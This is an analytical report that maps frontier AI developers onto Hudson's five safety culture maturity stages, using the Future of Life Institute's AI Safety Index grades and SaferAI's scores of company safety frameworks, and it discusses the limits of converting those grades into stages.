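# Placing Frontier AI Developers on Safety Culture Maturity Stages

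## The five stages and what each would look like in an AI company

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives safety in its decisions. Researchers who study oil platforms, airlines and nuclear plants often sort safety cultures into ordered stages, called a maturity ladder. The ladder runs from organizations whose managers mostly worry about getting caught to those where safety is part of everyone's ordinary work. The best-known version has five stages: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. Some observers now ask where frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the leading edge of capability, belong on this ladder. Few of these observers name a stage outright, and most of the evidence comes as letter grades, percentages, policy documents and accounts of incidents, which someone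 has to translate into stages.

### What safety culture means

*Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, a 2025 review by Curti, Gallo and colleagues, traces the term "safety culture" to the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which introduced it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. By the group's definition, an organization has a safety culture when nuclear safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, as "an overriding priority". In 1993, a British advisory committee defined it more broadly as the values, attitudes, competencies and patterns of behaviour that determine how committed an organization is to its safety programme and how well it carries it out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition refers to a collective commitment by leaders and individuals to emphasize safety "over competing goals". That wording appears in the National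 Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter on the offshore oil industry by a committee of US experts. It is the most useful of the three definitions for AI companies, because an organization reveals little about its culture when safety doesn't conflict with its other goals.

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of safety culture, and Curti and colleagues find no consensus on how to measure it either. One practical approach is to split culture into parts. Patrick Hudson, a safety researcher at Leiden University, separates an organization's values (what it regards as important) from its beliefs (what its people think works, and how they expect the world to react), its daily working practices and its ways of solving problems. His *Safety Management and Safety Culture* points out that organizations past the pathological stage have very similar values, including a high regard for safety,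 but differ in their beliefs and practices. A company's declaration that it puts safety first is therefore weak evidence of its stage.

Rule-following is also weak evidence of a safety culture. The National Academies committee warns that people often confuse the two, and that heavy emphasis on rules can exclude the frontline staff who are best at noticing when something is wrong.

### From three types to five stages

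The five stages grew out of a simpler scheme that Ron Westrum, a sociologist at Eastern Michigan University, began developing in the late 1980s. He sorted organizations by how they handle information, especially bad news. In a pathological organization, people hide information and managers punish anyone who brings it to them. In a bureaucratic one, managers tolerate people who bring them information but may ignore what they say, because each department is responsible only for its own work. In a generative one, managers look for information and train people to report it. Westrum (2016), in *Getting information flow*, ties these types to what people in each care about: power in the pathological type, turf and rules in the bureaucratic type, and the mission in the generative type.

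Westrum gives an ordinary example of this failure. In 1992, American helicopters and fighter jets had a near miss over Iraq (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not). Army and Air Force personnel talked about it one night in a bar they shared. In Westrum's account, nobody hid anything or punished anyone, but nobody reported the near miss either, because that was not clearly anyone's job. In 1994 it happened again, and this time two Black Hawk helicopters went down and 26 people died.

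According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Hudson came to safety work after the 1988 Piper Alpha oil rig disaster, which killed 167 men. Working in the oil and gas industry with Westrum's cooperation, he and his colleagues renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative" and added the reactive and proactive stages. They wanted a finer classification in words that industry employees would recognize, according to Goncalves Filho and Waterson's *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*. In a 2006 paper, Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson developed the five-stage framework from interviews and earlier literature. A companion study, *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity* (Hudson, Parker and Lawrie, 2006), examined how employees saw the framework.

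At the pathological stage, people treat safety as a nuisance. Hudson describes the attitude as "who cares as long as we're not caught". His closest example is the oil and gas business up to the mid-1980s, when hard men took risks and safety was each individual's own problem.

At the reactive stage, a company puts serious effort into safety after something has gone wrong. Engineers change the design, managers rewrite the procedure that failed, and senior people tend to blame the accident on someone's stupidity or inattention. Hudson notes that in the older oil industry, one could typically trace a rule about equipment or procedure to a specific accident. People learn this way, but mostly about accidents that have already happened.

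The calculative stage brings formal systems such as risk assessments, measurements, thresholds, and audits. Organizations at this stage can have an impressive safety record, but they still treat safety as an add-on to the real business. Hudson gives an example from Shell, where safety specialists were developing a method for mapping the barriers between a hazard and an accident, together with the recovery measures that limit the damage if the barriers fail. Some people trusted their system too much to plan for its failure, and argued that with adequate management the recovery measures were unnecessary. Hudson thought this view was dangerous at the time, and later came to see it as a sign of a calculative culture at best.

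At the proactive stage, people look for problems before they cause harm and act on weak signals. *Safety Culture*, a 1999 workshop paper by Hudson, describes how managers in an oil company at this stage walk around the site, discuss near misses as well as accidents, and provide time and money for improvements before an accident happens.

At the generative stage, safety is part of how everyone works, and bad news reaches those who can act on it. Hudson equates this stage with high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. People in these organizations maintain what he calls "chronic unease," meaning that a long run without accidents does not reassure them.

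Hudson's argument that organizations must climb the stages in order is more logical than empirical. A proactive culture includes the systems typical of a calculative one, so an organization has to build those systems first. Goncalves Filho and Waterson dispute this linear progression because employees' values and beliefs about safety can strengthen, weaken and relapse over short periods. Evidence that organizations climb the stages in order is limited, and their review quotes the safety scientist Andrew Hale, who wrote that researchers know "little or nothing" about whether a company can move up the scale at all. Hudson also expects companies to slip back, often just after a success, when managers decide that the problem has gone away.

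The instruments for assigning a stage are also often unvalidated. Of the 41 publications that Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed, 18 reported no check of reliability or validity. Curti and colleagues found that developers had validated only two of twelve newer models. A stage label summarises behaviour, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement.

### Behaviour under pressure, and differences inside one company

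A stage describes how an organization behaves when safety conflicts with other goals. Hudson observes that an organization may behave in an exemplary way in easy times, but when difficulties arise and what it knows conflicts with what it believes, it usually acts on belief. The National Academies committee reaches a similar view from the workers' side. Whatever the written policy, employees infer the real priority from what managers choose when production and safety conflict. A stage therefore becomes visible under production pressure, the push from schedules, money or rivals to do less safety work. Safety tends to lose under this pressure because a late product is an acute problem that somebody must fix today, while safety is a chronic concern that can usually wait another week.

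An AI company's safety culture is easiest to judge in the run-up to a release, especially when a competitor has just launched something better. A thorough evaluation in a quiet month is weaker evidence.

Different units of one organization can also be at different stages. The National Academies committee cites research finding that safety subcultures among British offshore workers varied with age, occupation, seniority, shift and previous experience of accidents. On a drilling rig, the contractors may shape the culture more than the oil company that hired them. Studies consistently find that senior executives rate their organization's safety culture higher than middle managers and frontline employees do, which is a reason to discount what chief executives say in interviews. A single label for an AI developer could hide the difference between a security team that hunts for intruders every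 night and a product team that treats the safety review as a form to fill in.

### The companies and their published policies

Only a few companies develop frontier AI. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also train large models, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The severe risks that people associate with AI developers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside its developers' control, differ from an oil company's main hazards, which are fire and explosion at known sites.

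A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. It may also include a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or deployment if those safeguards are not ready.

### A table of expected signs

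Hudson wrote his stage descriptions for oil and gas, and the version below adapts them to companies that train AI models. His own table covers communication, attitudes, the standing of the health and safety department, management behaviour and working conditions, and he reports that it was a reliable test for telling the stages apart in that industry. The entries below are inferences from his, and nobody has tested them in that way. The columns on incidents and safety teams stay fairly close to the original. The column on policy revision is the loosest, because the nearest equivalent in Hudson's table is a set of remarks about who rewrites procedures and when.

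*Expected signs of each stage in a frontier AI developer. Original translation of Hudson's oil and gas descriptions, not a published or validated instrument.*

| Stage | Incident handling | Authority of safety teams | Revisions of safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Staff keep incidents quiet. Outsiders discover them, and the company denies or minimizes them. | Safety staff have no standing. Managers sideline people who object. | The company writes what the law requires and no more. It drops a promise once the promise becomes inconvenient, without notice. |
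| Reactive | The company investigates after public harm, blames a person or a one-off error, and fixes that case. | The safety team gains staff and a hearing after a scandal, then loses them as attention fades. | New rules follow incidents and address the most recent one. |
| Calculative | The company logs and classifies incidents and publishes counts. Near misses enter the log, but few of them change anything elsewhere. | The safety team has a fixed place in the release process. It runs the required tests, and managers weigh the results against the schedule. | Revisions come in numbered versions with thresholds and definitions. The company checks whether it followed the text more often than whether the text was right. |
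| Proactive | Staff search for near misses, disclose them before anyone asks, and fix the whole class of problem. | The safety team can delay a training run or a release on ambiguous evidence, and has done so at a real cost. | The company tightens safeguards ahead of new capabilities and explains which earlier assumptions failed. |
| Generative | Anyone can raise a problem, and it quickly reaches someone who can act. Staff hear what happened next. | Research and product leads stop their own work when they see a danger. A small safety group advises on strategy. | The people who do the work write the rules, and the rules are short. A rule goes only when the practice behind it demonstrably holds without it. |

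Generative and pathological organizations can look much the same from outside. Hudson's generative organization has a small safety department and few written procedures because line staff do the safety work themselves. A pathological organization also has a tiny safety team and a thin policy. If a company dissolves its safety team and announces that safety is now everyone's job, the announcement is consistent with either stage. The same is true if the company deletes a commitment, which it may have outgrown or may simply have found burdensome.

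According to Hudson, the systems that an advanced organization drops are ones that helped it advance, so a young company dropping them early is a poor sign. Organizations that slip back tend to defend the change by pointing to their values, but Hudson calls this defence specious because nearly everyone past the pathological stage shares those values. A better question is whether people outside the former safety team now stop work on their own initiative. If nobody can name a case, there is little reason to think the company has reached the generative stage.

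### Why calculative and proactive look alike from outside

Telling a calculative culture from a proactive one is harder, and probably the more common problem for AI companies. Both produce policies, test results, audits and incident reports, as we would expect if Hudson is right that proactive organizations still use calculative systems. A published evaluation of a model's hacking ability would look the same in either case. The cultures differ in why the staff ran the test, how hard they tried to get a bad result, and what the managers would have done with one.

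Older industries took a long time to learn this. Before Piper Alpha, Hudson recalls, auditors would count fire extinguishers to see whether a site had as many as the law required, but they checked only indirectly whether the site was safe. Regulators had also asked for safety cases, documents meant to demonstrate that a company had its hazards under control. Most of these sat unused on shelves once finished, which an inspector who checked only that they existed would not have noticed.

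Numbers have the same weakness. At one company, the rate of injuries that caused lost working time fell, but trend analyses showed that a considerable part of the fall came from moving injured people to restricted work, which took their injuries out of the count. Hudson adds that attitudes to safety still shifted a good deal over those years. The improvement was therefore partly real, but the injury rate alone could not show how much. An AI company's reported pass rate on its own safety tests could easily reflect a similar mix of real improvement and changes in what is counted.

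Westrum describes a bleaker case, in which professors at the US Army War College found that the Army often required more training than units had time to complete. Unit commanders could not change the requirements, so they did some of the training and lied about the rest. According to Westrum, the top commanders did not know this was happening. An audit of the paperwork would have shown full compliance. Evaluation staff at an AI company who have four days for tests that need two weeks face the same temptation. They could even avoid lying outright by running a reduced version of each test and reporting that they ran it.

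Inside access helps, though perhaps less than one would hope, because the result depends on the assessment method. Goncalves Filho and Waterson cite a comparison in which a quantitative and a qualitative assessment of the same Norwegian oil and gas platform produced dramatically different descriptions of its safety culture.

Some observations can help distinguish a proactive company from a calculative one. In Hudson's description, managers at the calculative stage believe the company is doing well despite contrary evidence, and cannot admit that a solution may not work the first time. A company therefore looks more proactive if it admits that a safeguard failed, or that its own test missed something, without being forced to by a journalist or regulator. A release delayed because of an ambiguous result is stronger evidence, since the delay costs money. A problem that staff found where no policy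 required them to look is also stronger evidence.

All of these signs are flawed because the company decides whether to publish them. It can advertise the release it delayed and stay silent about the three it did not delay. The cases that would best distinguish the two stages, in which a researcher raised a doubt and a manager dismissed it, usually leave no public trace unless someone who was present talks about them.

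## Stage labels and expert grades for whole companies

Nobody seems to have published a safety culture maturity stage for a named AI company. Safety scientists have written about AI developers, and former employees and commentators have criticised them in detail, but they express their judgements as adjectives, headcounts or school grades. A reader can translate some of these into stages, some more easily than others.

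### The nearest things to a stage label

The EA Crux Project, a machine-written wiki, comes closest in form. One table on its safety culture page lists the five levels, from pathological to generative, without assigning them to companies. Another rates four companies on a different scale: Anthropic is "Strong by design", Google DeepMind "Moderate-Strong", OpenAI "Under pressure" and Meta "Capability-focused". The ratings fall in the same order as the wiki's rough estimates of the share of each company's staff working on safety, which run from about 20% at Anthropic down to 3–5% at Meta. A page like this deserves little weight, and its ratings don't correspond to the levels anyway. "Under pressure", for example, describes a company's circumstances and could apply at any stage.

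Olson's (2026) column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, also relies on headcounts, arguing that the people working on AI safety could perhaps all fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but headcount is a poor guide to stage. A small safety team fits either Hudson's pathological stage or his generative one, depending on whether the rest of the company is doing the safety work.

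Of the descriptions given by former employees, David Robinson's most resembles a maturity stage. Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 with an essay in The Atlantic. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, with their layers of backup and slow planning. Another passage, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), describes the company as "looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response". He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable.

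Robinson's description mostly matches Hudson's reactive stage, though Robinson does not use the word. The fit isn't perfect, because looking for problems is what proactive organizations do. The stage depends on whether OpenAI usually finds problems before or after they cause harm, and Robinson's remark about periodic failures suggests that it is too often after. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures are sensible, but a reactive company would also announce similar ones after an incident. However, Constantin notes that OpenAI shelved a new model's launch that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. A purely reactive company would have been less likely to do that.

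One likely reason nobody has gone further and named a stage is lack of access. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture at nuclear facilities, including leaders' commitment, attitudes to safety, how well employees understand the risks, and whether safety work gets enough resources. The proposal suggests that AI developers could have to provide similar evidence or score well enough in an independent assessment. Someone outside a company can't observe most of these things, so a careful safety scientist would have little to base a stage on.

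Some researchers might also object to the exercise itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a component that an organization can deploy. It describes culture as what makes certain actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one when safety demands it. Stage labels could encourage companies to treat culture as a component, since a company that wants to be called proactive can buy the systems that go with the label. A more mundane explanation is that most people who judge AI companies come from AI research and policy, where Hudson's ladder is unfamiliar and a letter grade needs no explaining.

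### The AI Safety Index

The fullest substitute for a stage label is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of outside experts grade the leading AI companies twice a year. The July edition covers nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind (based in Britain but owned by Google) are American; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese; and Mistral is French.

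The reviewers used 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment covers companies' tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders check those tests. Current Harms combines models' scores on safety benchmarks with the companies' records on incidents, privacy and military work. Safety Frameworks covers published policies, and Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability covers legal structure and whistleblowing. Information Sharing, the largest domain, with ten indicators, ranges from technical disclosure to lobbying on safety laws.

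The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Seven reviewers then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. They graded companies against absolute standards rather than against each other. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score.

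The letters follow the US grade point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. Overall scores appear to be rounded down to the nearest letter, so a 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7.

*Grades in the AI Safety Index of July 2026, with overall grades from December 2025 for comparison.*

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, Dec. 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
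|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D (1.12) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- (0.98) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
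| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Three companies are well ahead of the rest, but even they do badly on Existential Safety. The reviewers judged that none of the three had an explicit safety strategy for the systems they are trying to build. They credited the three mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. The reviewers also criticised the leading companies for weakening their pause commitments.

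The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025 and used the same six domains. It assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, using eight reviewers and evidence up to 8 November 2025. The top three companies were the same, in the same order. Anthropic also received a C+ in the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), so its overall grade has not changed across three editions.

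Small changes in score can produce misleading changes in letter grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between December and July because its score dropped by 0.03, though the July edition gives it a C in the table and a C+ in the text. Scores changed more further down the list. DeepSeek lost more than half its score and xAI almost half, while Meta was the only company whose score rose.

Some of this movement in the grades probably has little to do with the companies. Two reviewers left the panel between the editions and one joined, and the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, one on major incidents and one on military use. DeepSeek had no published safety framework in either edition, yet its grades for Risk Assessment and Governance both fell from D to F. Its safety culture is unlikely to have worsened that much in seven months. A real decline at xAI is more plausible, because the company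 skipped the survey for the first time and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### Ladder-like language in the reviewers' comments

Some of the reviewers' comments come close to stage labels, although the reviewers did not set out to assign companies to stages. The clearest example is their advice to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to move from "passive deference to regulation toward proactive safety research". They call it "complete passivity" when a company's strategy for existential safety is to rely entirely on government guidance.

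It is less clear which stage this passivity corresponds to. These companies are calculative if that stage means compliance, as the EA Crux Project treats it, but belong lower if a calculative company must build its own systems for managing risk. The answer also depends on what Chinese regulators require. According to the Future of Life Institute's background notes, binding national rules require security assessments before deployment, content labelling and records of where training data came from, with fines of up to 5% of turnover. According to the same notes, no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks or how to assess them. A company that only follows the law could therefore be calculative about harmful content while doing almost nothing about the most severe risks. It still wouldn't be pathological in Hudson's sense, because that stage is partly an attitude, and a company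 can defer to a regulator and still take safety seriously.

Another comment concerns timing, which separates the reactive stage from the proactive one. The reviewers advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is broadly used inside the company "rather than after". OpenAI had disclosed that external testing of its model finished only after a period of such use. If the company discovers a danger only then, its staff and systems have already been exposed to it.

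The reviewers' comments on Mistral come closest to describing pathological attitudes. They found that its leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it. But Mistral's leaders may sincerely believe that the risk is small. Hudson's pathological managers work with hazards that have already killed people, so it is easier to conclude that they don't care.

The word "culture" appears mainly in the advice to Meta. In December, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Meta "foster a culture that takes frontier-level risks more seriously". By July the reviewers had noticed a shift in attitude after a change of leadership, but they still wanted Meta to bring its culture into line with its whistleblowing policy. Meta had also published a fuller framework, run more evaluations and answered the survey, so we can't tell from its better grade how much attitudes had changed.

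### Turning grades into a stage

Converting the grades into a stage requires choosing which grades correspond to which stage and how to combine six domain grades into one result. The institute averages the domain grades to get its overall grade, but it doesn't match any grade to a stage. The conversions below are original to this report.

*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) offers some precedent for dividing a score into five maturity levels. It scores organizations on their awareness of AI reliability problems. A total of 20 to 29 points puts an organization at the third level, 30 to 39 at the fourth, which the paper calls proactive, and 40 to 47 at the fifth. The paper describes the result as indicative rather than definitive. That caution applies even more to the AI Safety Index, because its designers never intended it to measure maturity.

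The most obvious way to convert letter grades to stages is to ignore pluses and minuses and treat F as pathological, D as reactive, C as calculative, B as proactive and A as generative. Another is to divide the scale from 0 to 4.3 into five equal bands, each 0.86 points wide. To combine the domains, one can average them, or use only the weakest on the view that a company is only as safe as its weakest domain.

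Anthropic's six grades are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Converted to points, they add up as follows:

2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3 = 15.3

Anthropic's six domain grades average 2.55. The published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the domain scores before converting them to letters. Both numbers are a C+, so the average rule places Anthropic at the calculative stage. The weakest-domain rule uses only the D+ for Existential Safety and places it at the reactive stage.

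Changing the cut-offs to five equal bands gives a third answer. The proactive stage then begins at 2.58, so Anthropic's published score of 2.66 makes it proactive, but someone who calculated 2.55 from the letter grades alone would call it calculative.

Z.ai, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models, has grades of F, C-, D-, F, F and D. Its published score of 0.88 is a D-, which is the reactive stage under the average rule. The weakest-domain rule places the company at the pathological stage.

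*Stages that different conversion rules give for two companies. Original conversions, not placements by the institute or its reviewers.*

| Rule | Anthropic | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Published average, one letter per stage | Calculative | Reactive |
| Published average, five equal bands | Proactive | Reactive (by 0.02 points) |
| Weakest domain | Reactive | Pathological |

The weakest-domain rule has some appeal because averaging lets Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing offset its D+ on controlling future systems. A refinery with no plan for a large fire would get little credit for excellent paperwork. But the rule is crude. It puts six of the nine companies at the pathological stage because each has at least one F, so Meta is at the same stage as Mistral even though Meta's score is four times as high.

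A deeper problem with using the D+ to assign a stage is that the grade reflects both a company's culture and the difficulty of its task. The Existential Safety grade reflects how far a company is from being able to control very advanced AI, which nobody knows how to do yet. One reviewer called Anthropic's mitigation plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". A company could search hard for problems and act on weak signals, as proactive organizations do, and still get this grade. But a proactive company might also respond to an unsolved problem by slowing down, and several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, so the grade does partly reflect culture.

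The "pathological" label is doubtful for Z.ai because evidence is missing. The company got an F for Governance and Accountability because it has no published governance structure or whistleblowing channel. Some reviewers also noted that no cases of retaliation had been reported at the lower-ranked companies. The label implies that managers treat safety as a nuisance and worry mostly about being caught, but the F doesn't establish either.

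Anthropic's grades are compatible with any of the three middle stages. Z.ai's grades point to one of the bottom two, and the case for the lowest rests on documents the company hasn't published. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral come out as pathological on both the average and the weakest domain, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because none of the three answered the survey.

### How much weight the grades can bear

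The reviewers had no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. An outsider can't tell whether a C+ means that every reviewer thought the company was mediocre or that some were impressed and others appalled. For example, Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ in December to B- in July, even though one reviewer in the July edition judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The other reviewers may have thought that the new framework's detail outweighed its weaker promises, or the change in the panel may explain the rise, but readers can't check either explanation.

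Fixed weights, however, would let companies work out which indicators were easiest to improve, and an expert who saw a serious problem in one indicator couldn't lower the company's grade enough to reflect it. Keeping each expert's grades confidential may also make it easier for academics to grade companies that fund research in their field. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the experts.

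Each of the six domains counts for a sixth of the overall score, so Information Sharing counts as much as Existential Safety. Information Sharing is also the domain in which each of the top three companies does best. Without it, Anthropic's average, calculated from its letter grades, would fall from 2.55 to 2.40.

Disclosure also affects the other domains. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they reveal, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. A company can even lose credit by being open. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use of its models, and the reviewers then criticised the order of the two. The companies that did not disclose this may have done the same or worse.

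Despite these problems, the grades still have some value because disclosure is related to culture. Proactive organizations tend to reveal problems before anyone asks, and a company's refusal to answer 35 questions about its safety practices is some evidence about its culture. The Index may also lead companies to disclose more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, who claims that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. His position may bias him, but more than half of the companies now answer the survey, which attracted little interest at first.

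The reviewers graded practices, but a stage also describes attitudes and beliefs. This is the most important objection to using their grades to assign companies to stages. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture, because culture is hard to measure. Only two of the 37 indicators mention culture in their descriptions. One covers whether staff feel safe reporting concerns, and the other includes a "safety-oriented culture" among several aspects of risk governance. Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are benchmarks of model behavior. A company with a poor culture could do well on these by training its models to pass.

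Hudson's own work partly supports grading companies on their practices, because he argues that values differ little above the pathological stage. Grading attitudes from public documents would also be worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which presents scores by the nonprofit SaferAI, gives one company 75% for a "strong risk culture" because its framework mentions building risk-aware practices into daily work, which a company can do by writing one sentence. The AI Safety Index at least uses evidence of tests that a company has run and harms that have occurred.

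The remaining problem with practices is that one grade has to cover a whole company. The reviewers noticed a gap between what Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says about AI risk and how Google acts on policy, where they found Google "largely uncooperative". If the research unit and the parent company are at different stages, the C grade for Google DeepMind may not accurately describe either.

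Finally, Axios points out that the institute that publishes the grades has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that disagrees with that policy might still operate carefully. Mistral argued to Axios that the grading approach also penalizes companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add the safety controls their own uses require.

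The panel's concern doesn't make its observations wrong, since people who worry about a hazard often know the most about it. Harsh grading probably affects the stages more than the ranking. If the reviewers are too harsh on everyone, Anthropic still comes out ahead of Meta, and Meta ahead of Mistral. But a stage depends on the absolute grade, and Anthropic is only 0.04 points short of the B- that would make it proactive under the letter rule. A slightly more lenient panel would have moved it up a stage without any change at the company. The institute publishes the evidence its reviewers saw, so a second panel with different leanings could grade the same material. That would give some idea of how much of Anthropic's C+ is due to the graders rather than the company.

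## Scores of the published safety frameworks

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies. For each criterion, it gives the score, the relevant quotations and the reasoning, so readers can trace each score to the judgement behind it, which the AI Safety Index doesn't allow. The paper doesn't assign maturity stages, so the translations into stages below are this report's own.

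### How the scoring works

The twelve companies published their frameworks after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Six others that made the same promise, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had not published one. The researchers scored each company on 65 criteria. These criteria come from an earlier proposal, co-written by some of the same researchers, that adapted risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

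The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Risk identification covers whether a company lists the known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that it has reached the limit. Risk treatment covers the company's safeguards and how it checks that they keep working. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits, as well as the company's culture.

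Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% means it gives limited information, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. A company scores lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it "will".

One criterion, for example, is how often a company repeats its tests for dangerous capabilities. For full marks, the framework must give and justify a schedule in both time and computing power used for training. Anthropic, the only company to specify both, gets 100%. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gets 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Google DeepMind gets 10% because it replaced a set schedule with "regular" evaluations, and OpenAI gets 0%. After weighting, this criterion adds about 1.25 percentage points to Anthropic's overall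 score of 34%.

Counting what the policies contain gives much more favorable results. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR found requirements on evaluation frequency in nine of twelve published policies, and accountability mechanisms in all twelve. Stelling and colleagues gave only five companies more than 10% for evaluation frequency, because they scored how detailed a commitment was as well as whether it was present.

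*Scores from Stelling and colleagues, in percent.*

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
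| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Peer ceiling | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

The peer ceiling is the score an imaginary company would get by copying the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each criterion. It is 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting commitments their peers have already made. (The study's abstract gives 51%, apparently because its summary uses 28% rather than 39% for risk analysis.) Even at 54%, a framework would still have important gaps by the study's own scale.

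### What the culture scores measure

Culture makes up a tenth of the governance score, or 2.5% of the overall score. It has three equally weighted criteria. "Tone from the top" covers language in the framework that shows a strong commitment to managing risk. "Risk culture" covers a commitment to building a risk culture, or things that contribute to one, such as training and safety drills. "Speak-up culture" covers clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to staff raising concerns.

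*Culture scores from Stelling and colleagues, in percent.*

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 | 50 | 90 | 63 |
| xAI | 50 | 50 | 75 | 58 |
| G42 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 47 |
| NVIDIA | 25 | 75 | 10 | 37 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 10 | 75 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Amazon | 50 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 25 | 0 | 12 |
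| Magic | 25 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Naver | 25 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Cohere | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Meta | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

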